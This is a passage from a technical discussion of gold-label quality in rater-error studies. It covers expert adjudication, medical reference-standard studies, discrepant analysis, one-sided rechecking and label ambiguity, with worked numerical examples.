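The researchers also have to decide what to do with unsettled cases. The rater in the earlier example approved 134 of 200 outputs, or 67%. Suppose experts mark 110 of the outputs correct and 70 incorrect, and can't settle the other 20. The true share of correct outputs could be anywhere from 55% to 65%, and the perception gap anywhere from 2 to 12 points. If the rater approved 30 of the 70 incorrect outputs and 12 of the 20 unsettled ones, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 38% (30/78) to 51% (42/82). Leaving out the unsettled outputs would give a single rate of 43% (30/70), but it would apply only to the outputs experts could settle, which are probably easier for raters too.

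### Three ways to settle a disagreement

Majority vote takes little effort and keeps the experts' labels independent. It fails if most of the experts share a blind spot, as in the example of the false claim. It also doesn't take the experts' reasons into account, so a single expert who has found a real error is outvoted by two who missed it.

Discussion lets an expert who is right persuade the others, but a confident or senior expert can also persuade them of something false. If three experts who are each right 85% of the time always adopt the most forceful member's view, the final label is right 85% of the time, compared with 93.9% for a majority vote of three independent experts. When three sleep technologists met to discuss disputed segments, Schaekermann and colleagues noticed that the discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant person or the one who seemed most expert. A video call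 didn't solve the problem, which is one reason the later web-based procedure hid the experts' identities.

Studies that can't gather a panel often let a senior expert decide. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a study from Egypt, three eye doctors graded each photograph. If they did not all agree, one of two consultants with at least 14 years of experience chose the final grade.

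Three independent experts who are each right 85% of the time disagree on 38% of outputs, so a senior expert who settles their disagreements decides a large share of the labels. The majority is right on 85% of these disputed outputs, and the senior expert has to do better than that to improve on a vote. Being right on about 95% of them would raise the accuracy of the whole dataset to 97.8%, while being right on only about 75% would lower it to 90.1%. A senior expert's overall accuracy can overstate their accuracy on disputed outputs, which are usually harder than average. Any bias the senior expert has, such as a dislike of long answers, can affect every disputed label.

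When two experts disagree, a third can settle it by labeling the output without seeing their labels, which costs less than having a full panel label everything. If there are two possible labels and the experts make errors independently, two experts who are each right 85% of the time disagree on 25.5% of outputs. Having a third, equally accurate expert label only those outputs gives the same result as a majority vote of three, with an average of about 2.26 labels per output instead of 3.

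### The same AI system under two sets of gold labels

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared majority vote with discussion as ways to set gold labels for an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease. Three retina specialists separately graded photographs of the retina as showing no, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative disease. They then discussed every image on which they differed until all three agreed. Each of the 1,813 images therefore had two gold labels, the majority grade from before the discussion and the consensus grade from after it.

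The specialists rarely saw serious disease that the consensus rejected, but they often missed disease that it confirmed. The consensus found moderate or worse disease in 210 images. Individual specialists had identified 74% to 82% of these. Their majority vote had identified 88%, missing 25, and had wrongly flagged only 10 of the other 1,603 images. The vote did much worse on mild disease. Of the 125 images that the consensus called mild, the majority had called 58 healthy.

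Krause and colleagues then scored three versions of the AI system against both sets of labels. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. These are the results for moderate or worse disease:

| Version of the AI system | Majority vote as gold | Consensus as gold |
|---|---|---|
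| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with higher image resolution | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full new system | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The new system scored the same under both sets of labels, but its measured improvement was 0.034 under the majority labels and 0.044 under the consensus. Higher resolution seemed to account for about three quarters of the improvement under the majority labels and two fifths under the consensus.

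The difference was larger for detecting mild or worse disease. Higher resolution improved the AUC by less than 0.01 when measured against the majority labels, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus. A likely explanation is that the specialists had missed some of the same tiny lesions, called microaneurysms, as the low-resolution system. These could be a single pixel or smaller at low resolution and about seven pixels at high resolution. If the gold label is "healthy" because two specialists overlooked a microaneurysm, a system or human rater that finds it is marked wrong.

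The consensus is probably closer to the truth, but the specialists discussed only the images they disagreed on, so they didn't catch any lesion that all three had missed. They also helped make the labels used to measure their own accuracy, so they look more accurate than they would against an outside standard.

Krause and colleagues also had the same images graded by three ophthalmologists who had no part in the consensus. Each found 75% to 76% of the moderate or worse cases, and their majority vote found 83.8%. If their errors were independent, the vote would be expected to find about 85%. If all three always missed the same tenth of the cases and erred independently on the rest, it would be expected to find about 84%. A sample of 210 cases is far too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

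### Two panels can reach different conclusions

A panel that settles all its disagreements might have reached different conclusions with other members. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested this by giving the same chest X-rays to two panels. They divided nine radiologists into two groups, and three from each group examined each of 1,100 images for six findings. The radiologists first worked alone, then discussed disagreements within their panel through anonymous written comments. After two rounds, the researchers settled the rest by majority vote.

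Discussion settled 88% of disagreements within two rounds. Agreement between the two panels was much less impressive. The next table gives Krippendorff's alpha between two individuals and between the two panels:

| Finding | Two individuals | Panels' majority votes | Panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
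| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The panels agreed with each other more often than individuals did on every finding. But discussion clearly increased agreement between the panels for only two findings, fractures and fluid in the lungs. On one image, both panels discussed a possible collapsed lung and reached opposite answers. One panel also reported every finding except fractures more often than the other, with 25 to 66 more positive cases per finding.

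Agreement on nodules fell because the panels could hedge. One panel was more likely to hedge about a possible nodule than to call it absent, and Duggan and colleagues counted a hedge as "present" when they calculated alpha. A "cannot be settled" option therefore needs its own category in the analysis, because recoding it as a yes or a no brings back some of the arbitrariness it was meant to remove.

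Differences between panels can greatly change measured rater error. Suppose a rater disagrees with one panel on 30% of outputs, and a second panel also disagrees with the first on 30%. The rater's measured error against the second panel could then be anywhere from 0%, if both reject the first panel's label on the same outputs, to 60%, if they reject it on entirely different ones. Borgohain and Mariathas cite the same range for AI systems, whose agreement with gold labels can vary from 40% to 100% if the labels are 70% reproducible. Duggan and colleagues measured only reproducibility, so their results can't show which panel was right.

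### Requiring two readers to change a label

Researchers who ask experts to audit existing gold labels need a rule for when an objection changes a label. In *Wrong but Useful*, Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) reversed a label only if two readers both supported the change. They were testing whether an AI model's message could help another model solve a problem even if the message's answer was wrong. A message with a correct answer would be expected to help, so labelling one as wrong by mistake would undermine the finding.

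The readers, two of the authors, separately audited 13 selected problems without seeing the automatic labels or knowing which messages had helped. They agreed on 42 of 49 required judgements, for a kappa of 0.61. They agreed more often on whether a model's answer was correct (34 of 37) than on whether the official reference answer was correct (8 of 12, for a kappa of 0.14). No answer label met the condition for reversal, but eight disagreements across the audit were never adjudicated.

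Reversing a label only when two readers both object protects correct labels but leaves many wrong ones in place. Suppose each reader independently notices 70% of wrong labels and mistakenly objects to 5% of correct ones. Both readers would then object to only 49% of the wrong labels, leaving about half in place, and to 0.25% of the correct ones. Reversing a label when either reader objects would catch 91% of the wrong labels but also reverse nearly 10% of the correct ones.

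Yang and colleagues report how their main result changes under other rules. The result is the number of wrong-answer messages that repeatedly helped one family of models, Gemma, minus the number expected by chance:

| Treatment of the labels | Excess of helpful wrong messages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Require two readers for a reversal | 48.3 | 24.8 to 74.1 |
| Accept every objection to an answer by a single reader | 45.5 | 22.7 to 70.6 |
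| Drop every problem with a disagreement | 36.2 | 15.7 to 59.5 |
| Drop all 13 audited problems | 21.7 | 5.2 to 40.5 |
| Treat 48 helpful messages outside the main audited problems as correct | 3.1 | −12.4 to 22.3 |

The first two figures are close, so the choice between one reader and two made little difference. The larger falls are harder to interpret because the researchers had chosen most of the audited problems for their strong effects, so dropping them would reduce the result even if every label were right. The final row rests on a deliberately extreme assumption, but it shows how much the result depends on labels that the two readers didn't check. An automated screen couldn't determine whether 15 of those 48 answers were correct.

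### What adjudication can repair

Adjudication works best on slips, where an expert overlooks something they know how to recognise, such as a fracture. In the X-ray study, once one radiologist pointed out a fracture, the others generally accepted it. If three experts each miss 25% of errors independently, a majority vote misses 15.6% of them, but only 1.6% are missed by all three. A discussion in which anyone can point out an error could therefore catch nearly all of them, provided the others recognise each error once they see it.

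Slips can also make an expert disagree with their own earlier label. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal but non-cancerous cells repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Researchers can check for this problem before paying for a panel by having the same expert label a sample twice, with a gap in between.

Adjudication can make up for one grader's missing expertise if someone else on the panel has it. *Grader variability* gives an idea of how slips and gaps in expertise mix in practice. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the specialists' consensus. Of these differences, 69 were missed microaneurysms, 39 were about whether a mark was a real lesion or an artefact of the photograph, and 30 were about whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a small bleed.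 The ophthalmologists may have just overlooked the missed microaneurysms, but telling a microaneurysm from a bleed takes skill.

Experts can pass some of this skill on by explaining their decisions. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) tested this with ten eye care professionals who weren't specialists. All of them learned which difficult cases they had got wrong, and those who also saw specialists' discussions of those cases understood the correct diagnoses better. But if nobody on a panel has the necessary knowledge, discussion can only make the panel more confident, and the researchers need a different expert.

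Discussion can't supply missing information either. HealthBench had a separate group of physicians mark which questions lacked context or were ambiguously phrased. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of these cases, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Where the only uncertainty was a gap in medical knowledge, the rate was almost unchanged, at 13.4%. This suggests that researchers could reduce disagreement by providing details such as a patient's age or current medicines. Most disagreement would remain, however, because these categories explained only about 3% of its variation.

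Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would help even less. Differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their labels. Removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

Some disagreements that look like errors arise because experts apply different standards. Some of Krause and colleagues' specialists counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina as a warning sign for swelling, but the agreed protocol set the limit at one. The specialists discovered the difference through discussion and regraded the affected images. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), a procedure for group judgements, people first judge an item separately, then discuss their criteria and write a guideline for similar items. A written rule can settle many later cases without another meeting, although some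 questions have more than one defensible rule.

Raters need to know about any new rule the panel makes before they start rating. If the panel decides to fail answers without a source, but the raters judge only whether an answer is true, the study will count them as wrong whenever they approve a true answer that has no source.

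## What happens when only disputed labels are rechecked

Expert panels are expensive, so researchers often ask an expert to recheck only the outputs on which the rater and the gold label disagree. If the expert sides with the rater, the researchers change the gold label. When the rater and the gold label agree, the researchers assume that both are right. This method corrects many wrong gold labels, but it misses outputs on which the rater and the gold label agree and are both wrong. Rechecking can therefore lower a rater's measured error rate but can't raise it.

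### How rechecking changes the measured error

Suppose a rater judges 1,000 outputs and is wrong on 200, the gold labels are wrong on 100, and an expert who never makes mistakes rechecks every disagreement. The rater's measured error rate then depends on how many mistakes the rater and the gold labels share.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Only the rater wrong | 180 | 120 |
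| Only the gold label wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Disagreements that the expert rechecks | 260 | 140 |
| Measured rater error before rechecking | 26% | 14% |
| Measured rater error after rechecking | 18% | 12% |
| True rater error | 20% | 20% |

When errors are independent, rechecking only the disputed labels improves the measured error from 6 points too high to 2 points too low. When errors are mostly shared, the measured error is already 6 points too low, and rechecking makes it 8 points too low.

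Let r be the share of outputs on which the rater is wrong, g the share on which the gold label is wrong, and b the share on which both are wrong. The measured error is r + g − 2b before rechecking and r − b afterwards. Rechecking brings it closer to the true error, r, only if b is less than g/3, that is, if the rater shares fewer than a third of the gold label's mistakes. Even if the errors are independent, rechecking makes the measurement less accurate when the rater is wrong on more than a third of outputs. For example, if r is 40% and g is 10%, the measured error is 42% before rechecking and 36% afterwards.

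A lower error rate after rechecking is not evidence that the new labels are better. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), advice from the US regulator to makers of medical tests, points out that even settling disagreements by coin flip would improve apparent agreement. In the example with independent errors, coin flips would settle about half of the 260 disagreements in the rater's favour and cut the measured error from 26% to about 13%.

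### The false positive rate and the perception gap

Rechecking disputed labels catches most false fails, because a skilled rater accepts most correct outputs and so disagrees with most false fails. In the earlier example of a weaker and a stronger model, raters accepted 30% of both models' incorrect outputs, but the measured rates were 33% and 49%. If a perfect expert rechecked the disagreements, the measured rates would fall to 30% and 29%.

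When some gold labels are false passes, rechecking only disputed labels can make an accurate measurement wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 incorrect outputs are labeled pass, the other 90 are labeled fail, and there are no false fails. The rater accepts 40 of the 100, including 4 of the false passes, as expected if the rater's errors are independent of the gold label's. The measured false positive rate is 36/90, or 40%, which matches the true rate. Rechecking uncovers the 6 false passes that the rater rejected, and the rate falls to 36/96, or 37.5%. If the rater's 40 had included 8 of the false passes, the measured rate would already have been too low, at 32/90, or about 36%, and rechecking would have lowered it to 32/92, or about 35%.

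Rechecking only disputed labels can make the measured perception gap more accurate even when it makes the measured overall error rate less accurate. After rechecking, the only gold-label mistakes that still distort the gap are those the rater shared. If all 100 gold errors in the first example were false passes and the rater shared 80 of them, the measured gap would be 10 points too small before rechecking and 8 points too small afterwards.

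But rechecking can also make the measured gap less accurate when false passes and false fails in the gold label cancel out. If the gold label had made 50 errors of each kind, the measured gap would have been right. Suppose the rater agreed with the gold label on 40 of the false passes but only 5 of the false fails. Rechecking would correct 10 false passes and 45 false fails, leaving the gap 3.5 points too small.

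A study of training can miss a real increase in rater error if only disputed labels are rechecked. Errors that the rater and the gold label share are never disputed, so they are not counted. If rater error rises from 20% to 30% while shared errors rise from 2% to 12%, the error measured after rechecking is 18% both times.

### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution, and in the 1990s they argued about using it to evaluate new tests for chlamydia. The new tests copied the bacteria's genetic material until there was enough to detect, so they could find infections missed by culture, the older method of growing the bacteria in a laboratory. Green, Black and Johnson (1998) explain in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* that a new test that is more sensitive than the reference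 test can produce many positive results in infected people who test negative on the reference test. Researchers therefore ran further tests on samples that were positive only on the new test, and reclassified people as infected when those tests confirmed an infection.

Critics objected that the new test's results determined which samples were rechecked. Green and his co-authors argued that this method typically gave less biased estimates of specificity than comparison with culture did. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, replied that the method could substantially overestimate both sensitivity and specificity. Hadgu also considered it unscientific, because a test under evaluation should play no part in deciding who has the disease.

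A hypothetical example shows what each side got right. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 are infected. Culture detects 70 of them and never flags a healthy person. The new test detects 90, including 63 of the 70 that culture detected, and wrongly flags 9 healthy people. A perfect third test then rechecks everyone who tested positive on the new test but negative on culture.

| | True value | Measured against culture | After discrepant analysis |
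|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the new test | 90% | 90% | 92.8% |
| Specificity of the new test | 99% | 96.1% | 99.0% |

Discrepant analysis nearly eliminates the error in specificity, as its defenders said. But it overestimates sensitivity, because it adds only infections that the new test detected and leaves out the 3 that both tests missed.

The third test may also repeat the new test's mistakes. If both react to the same contamination, the third test might confirm 6 of the 9 false alarms, and the new test would appear to flag only 0.3% of healthy people when it actually flags 1%. Doctors using it to screen 10,000 people, 100 of them infected, would then expect about 33 false alarms alongside 90 correct detections, but would get 99 false alarms.

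*Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods* is a meta-analysis that includes four studies in which researchers rechecked disagreements between standard methods and a panel that uses PCR, a method of copying DNA. The rechecks also used PCR, and according to the meta-analysis, they were not independent. They generally supported the panel's result when only the panel had found a pathogen, but they more often supported the standard methods when only those had found one. An AI judge might not be an independent check either if it settles disagreements between human raters and gold labels drafted by a similar model.

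The FDA sided with the critics and called discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution". In its hypothetical example, a new test and an older one disagree on 9 of 220 people. After a perfect recheck of those 9, the new test appears to be wrong about only 1 person, but it is actually wrong about 8. The recheck misses the other 7 because the older test is wrong about them too, so the two tests agree. The new test's apparent sensitivity rises from 90.9% to 97.8%, although its true sensitivity is 86.3%.

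*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, likewise reports that experts typically advise against the method because it is biased. Some researchers now recheck disagreements but leave the original figures unchanged. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* does this for a joint fluid test. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements. The study states that this does not establish which result was correct, and it reclassified no results.

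Other studies still use the rechecked results as a standard. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* used a third test to recheck samples on which two respiratory virus tests disagreed, then scored the original two against the majority result.

Having a third expert settle disagreements works well between two gold labellers, but not when one of the two is the rater whose accuracy the researchers want to measure. Suppose the rater is wrong 20% of the time, the gold label and the third expert are each wrong 10%, and all errors are independent. The rater differs from the majority of the three on only 17% of outputs, because the rater's own vote counts toward that majority.

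### Rechecking some of the agreements too

The remedy is to have the expert also recheck a random sample of the outputs on which the rater and the gold label agree. In the example with mostly shared errors, the two disagree on 140 outputs and agree on 860. The expert rechecks all 140 disagreements and finds 120 rater errors. The researchers then pick a random quarter of the agreements, 215 outputs, and the expert finds that both verdicts are wrong on 20.

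Each output in the sample represents four agreements, so the estimated number of shared errors is 20 × 4 = 80. Adding the 120 errors from the disagreements gives 200 errors, which matches the true rate of 20%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 140 errors out of 355 rechecked outputs, or 39%, because the expert checked every disagreement but only a quarter of the agreements. The FDA guidance warns against such unweighted calculations.

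The estimate has a margin of error of about 3 points for these 1,000 outputs. A simple random sample of 355 outputs would have a margin of about 3.3 points, so rechecking every disagreement adds little precision here. It helps more when shared errors are rare. In the example with independent errors, rechecking all the disagreements and a quarter of the agreements gives a margin of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for a simple random sample of the same size.

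A very small sample of agreements can be falsely reassuring. If the expert checks 50 of the 860 and finds no errors, as many as 6% of the agreements could still be wrong, which would add about 5 percentage points to the rater's error rate.

Including undisputed outputs in the batch also hides which ones are disputed. This matters because an expert who knows that every output is in dispute may look harder for faults than usual. Even with a mixed batch, the expert must be more reliable than the people being checked and must not share their mistakes.

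### One-sided checks in AI evaluation

Rechecking only disagreements shows which of two judges makes more mistakes. If the expert is always right, it also gives the exact difference in the number of mistakes, because shared mistakes add equally to both totals. In the FDA's example, the recheck finds 1 error by the new test and 8 by the older one, while the true totals are 8 and 15. The difference is 7 either way, but the older test has eight times as many errors as the new one in the recheck and only about twice as many in the true totals.

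*Adapt or Calibrate?* reviewed a sample of the medical-image answers on which an AI judge and a text-matching program differed, and found that the judge was right in 91.3% of them. If that sample was representative, the judge was wrong in about 230 of the 2,682 differences. But the two also agreed on 125,931 answers. If both were wrong about just 1% of those, the judge would have made another 1,259 errors that this review could not find, more than five times as many as it made among the differences.

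Researchers sometimes choose which outputs to recheck by their score instead of by disagreement with a rater. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe what activates features, which are patterns of activity inside a model. A feature might respond to the names of cities, for example. The gold descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database, and a language model had written them. An AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how well each new description matched the gold one, from 0 to 1.

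The researchers then examined 100 descriptions that had scored 0:

| Reason for the score of 0 | Share |
|---|---|
| The gold description was wrong, noisy or ambiguous | 43.5% |
| The trained model made a genuine error | 27% |
| The feature was active too rarely to describe easily | 18% |
| The AI judge failed to recognise a good match | 11% |

One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". The trained model correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the gold description was about technical and computational terms. The paper also counts the rarely active features as errors by the trained model, which brings the model's share of the errors to about 45%. If a human rater had approved all 100 descriptions, the AI judge, using the gold labels, would have counted every approval as a mistake, though only about 45 were wrong.

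The paper concludes that automated scores may underestimate the trained model. That is plausible, but this check could only find scores that were too low, because nobody rechecked the high ones. The audit of SWE-bench Verified similarly looked at tasks that a model often failed. A wrong description that matched a wrong gold description would have scored highly and been missed. Such matches are a real possibility because the model learned from other Neuronpedia descriptions and could have picked up their typical mistakes.

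A small share of undeserved high scores could cancel out the correction. Suppose 1,000 descriptions include 100 that score 0 and 700 that score 1. If 55 of the zeros should have been ones, correcting them raises the number of ones from 700 to 755. But if 8% of the original 700 ones (56) were also undeserved, correcting those too would lower the number to 699.

Some of the paper's evidence also covers high-scoring descriptions. In a separate test, a simulator used each description to predict where in a text the feature would be active, and the researchers measured how well the predictions correlated with the real activity, with 100 as a perfect correlation. The trained model's descriptions averaged 45.1 and the gold descriptions 43.3. This supports the view that the gold descriptions were often poor, although the difference is small and the simulator had also learned from Neuronpedia's descriptions.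 Checking a random sample of the high-scoring descriptions by hand would show more directly how many of those scores were undeserved.

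## Tasks that have no single correct label

Rechecking a gold label helps only if there is a right label to find. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a child should start with the piano or the guitar, and it recommends the piano in two sentences. Of 100 experienced music teachers, 60 would accept this answer and 40 would reject it as too short. The gold label has to be "correct" or "incorrect", so the researchers follow the majority and record "correct". If raters judge as the teachers do, 40% of them will reject the answer, and the researchers will count every rejection as an error even though nobody has overlooked or misunderstood anything.

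Checking facts can't settle how long the chatbot's answer about piano lessons should be. The gold label on that answer is forced, because the researchers had to pick one of two defensible verdicts, and either choice makes some careful raters look mistaken. If the chatbot had instead written that a standard piano has 98 keys, a gold label of "correct" would be wrong, and anyone could count the keys and fix it.

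### The ambiguity floor

Let p be the share of qualified judges who would accept an output. If the gold label follows the majority, raters who judge like the experts will appear to be wrong at a rate of

1 − max(p, 1 − p)

This is 40% for an output that splits judges 60/40 and 2% for one that splits them 98/2. It is a floor because the opposite label would produce a higher rate. (A rater could beat it by guessing what most experts would say, but the study would then be measuring how well the rater predicts other people.)

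The floor for a whole study is the average over its outputs, so it depends on how many of them are ambiguous. In this invented example, training makes more of a model's outputs ambiguous, and raters always judge exactly like the experts:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that split judges 60/40 | 20% | 50% |
| Outputs that split judges 98/2 | 80% | 50% |
| Measured rater error, majority label as gold | 9.6% | 21% |
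| Measured rater error, one random expert's label as gold | 12.7% | 26% |

The measured error more than doubles, although the raters are no worse at judging. The last row is higher because a single expert is sometimes in the minority. Two people drawn at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48% for a 60/40 split. In HealthBench, a rater who judged just like another physician would therefore appear wrong on about 22.5% of cases, though some of the physicians' disagreements were probably mistakes.

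The perception gap can move in either direction. Suppose 60% of experts reject each ambiguous output, and the clear outputs are half good and half bad. The majority label counts every ambiguous output as incorrect, but raters still approve 40% of them. After training, the measured gap grows from 8 to 20 points, and the measured false positive rate rises from 15% to 27%. This looks like a model that has learned to mislead people. If most experts accept the ambiguous outputs instead, the gap goes from −8 to −20 points, and raters seem to have become too strict.

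### Noise or information

Many researchers treat disagreement between annotators as noise to remove. The best argument for this view is that much disagreement comes from mistakes. For example, an answer with an invented citation is unacceptable even if 40% of experts accept it because they didn't look the citation up. If researchers studying rater error treat every expert's label as a legitimate view, they will fail to count these mistakes.

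The opposing view is that disagreement between annotators gives information about the item, which a single label discards. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, call the idea of one correct interpretation a myth. They asked annotators which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. In one sentence, patients given gadolinium agents, which make scans clearer, showed signs of a skin and organ disease. Some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". Both readings are reasonable, and most experts couldn't tell the two relations apart in a sentence. When a sentence was clear, such as one describing antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus, everyone chose the same relation.

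Disagreement about an ambiguous sentence should persist however many people label it, whereas random slips should average out. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with 496 sentence pairs. They recruited 50 people per pair and had an average of 39 ratings left after removing unreliable workers. The raters used a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. If a pair has one true answer and people miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single cluster around it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one model with a single cluster and another that allowed several, then checked which better predicted ratings they had held back.

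For 20% of the pairs, a second cluster held more than a fifth of the ratings. People disagreed, for example, about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. But most pairs had only one cluster, which supports the older view for those pairs. A second cluster also doesn't show that both answers are defensible. If a third of people misunderstand the same word, their ratings will also form a stable cluster, and collecting more ratings won't remove it.

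Disagreement seems to be more common when people judge overall quality. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators compared two AI responses to the same request. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in the other, HelpSteer2, were diverging. They then examined samples of these pairs for the causes:

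| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

These causes overlap, and the table omits several others, such as refusals. Identifying the causes also took judgement, and the three authors who did it agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). Still, most of the disagreements seem to have been about what people wanted from an answer. Training could plausibly increase such disagreements. Zhang and colleagues note earlier evidence that annotators tend to favour longer responses, so a model trained on their verdicts may write longer answers. Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets.

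The view that disagreement is noise is strongest for the errors in the table. Annotators may disagree because one of them missed an error or because they differ on how much it matters, and only the second is a difference of opinion. If one annotator missed a false claim, the pair should count as a rater mistake.

Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, call the habit of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap". Aroyo and Welty go further, claiming that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. That is hard to accept for factual claims, because the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment agreed fairly well about factual errors but still missed most of them in assertive outputs.

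Experts disagree about some outputs because of a mistake and about others because of real ambiguity. The reasons they give each other during adjudication can show which one caused a particular disagreement.

### Ambiguous outputs hide the difference between good and bad raters

On a clear output that splits judges 98/2, a careful rater is wrong 2% of the time and a rater who flips a coin is wrong 50%. On a 60/40 output, the error rates are 40% and 50%. A study with mostly ambiguous outputs can therefore barely distinguish careful work from guessing.

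Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, found that ambiguity can make AI judges look as reliable as people. One of their tests used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Five people had labelled each pair. Elangovan and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, label each pair 20 times, and compared its most common label with the people's. The figures here are Krippendorff's alpha:

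| How many people agreed | Share of pairs | Between individual people | Between the AI's majority label and the people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The AI seems slightly more reliable than a person over all pairs. But it did worse than people on the pairs where the people all agreed, and better on the pairs where they disagreed.

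The comparison is somewhat unfair to both the AI and the people. People's alpha of 1.00 in the second row is guaranteed because that row includes only pairs on which they agreed, and a sixth person would probably have disagreed on a few. On disputed pairs, the AI has an advantage because its figures compare two majorities, which vary less than individual labels. The most useful result is probably that the AI's label differed from the people's on 11% of the pairs where all five people agreed. Most of these differences are probably real mistakes, and the overall alpha doesn't show them.

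Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a labeller that chose at random. If two people give opposite yes-or-no labels, a random third label always matches one of them. Suppose two people agree on only 40 of 100 items. A coin flip will match each person on about 50, so random labels appear to agree with people more than people agree with each other.

They propose reporting results separately for items with different levels of human agreement. In the earlier training example, measured rater error would be 2% on clear outputs and 40% on ambiguous ones both before and after training, showing that the apparent rise came entirely from a change in the mix of outputs. However, sorting the outputs correctly takes several expert labels for each, and those labels should come from people other than the raters.

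### Dropping ambiguous outputs

Researchers can also exclude ambiguous outputs, as QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, did with ambiguous questions. The remaining gold labels are easier to defend, but the result covers only clear cases. If training makes half of a model's outputs ambiguous, a study that drops them can't show how raters respond to that half. Researchers should at least report how many outputs they dropped in each condition. HelpSteer2's original release left out the examples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues could study those examples only because they had access to the individual annotations.

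A small panel also misses many ambiguous outputs. Three experts will all give the same label to a 60/40 output 28% of the time by chance (0.6³ + 0.4³). If researchers in the training example kept only the outputs on which all three experts agreed, the measured rater error would still rise from about 5% to 12%. With five experts, it would rise from about 3% to 6%. Dropping disputed outputs therefore reduces the false increase but doesn't eliminate it.

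### Letting labellers mark every defensible answer

Instead of making experts choose one label, researchers can ask them to mark every label they consider reasonable, which gives a response set. For the piano answer, a teacher could mark "correct", "incorrect" or both. Response sets can show a difference that forced choices don't show. Suppose that in one group of 100 teachers, 60 think only "correct" is reasonable and 40 think only "incorrect" is. In a second group of 100, 20 think only "correct" is reasonable, and the other 80 consider both labels reasonable and flip a coin if they have to choose. Forced choices would come out 60/40 in both groups, but 40 teachers in the first group think a rater who approves the answer is wrong, and none in the second group do.

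*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters when researchers choose an AI judge, using 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. The usual method, picking the judge that agrees best with people's forced choices, selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets. This is the worst case, so the typical loss may be much smaller.

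An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, explains how people's views turn into forced choices. Let θ be the share of people who would give each response set if they worked carefully. A table E gives the chances that a slip changes someone's response set, and a table F gives the chances that someone with a particular set picks each label when forced to choose. The distribution of forced choices is then

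O = F(Eθ)

In the second piano case, nobody slips and F splits the "both" group evenly between the labels, so "correct" gets 20% + 80%/2 = 60%. Many other combinations of views, slips and habits also produce 60%, so researchers can't infer people's views from forced choices without collecting some response sets or making strong assumptions.

The model assumes that everyone resolves doubt in the same way, but an AI judge may resolve it differently from people. Suppose people and the judge both consider "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable labels for a comment. If people pick "toxic" when in doubt and the judge picks "not toxic", forced choices will show a disagreement where there is none.

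Hurried raters and experts could differ in the same way. If both labels are defensible for 20% of outputs, and raters approve 80% of those while experts approve 20%, the measured perception gap is 12 points, even though the two groups agree completely about which labels are defensible.

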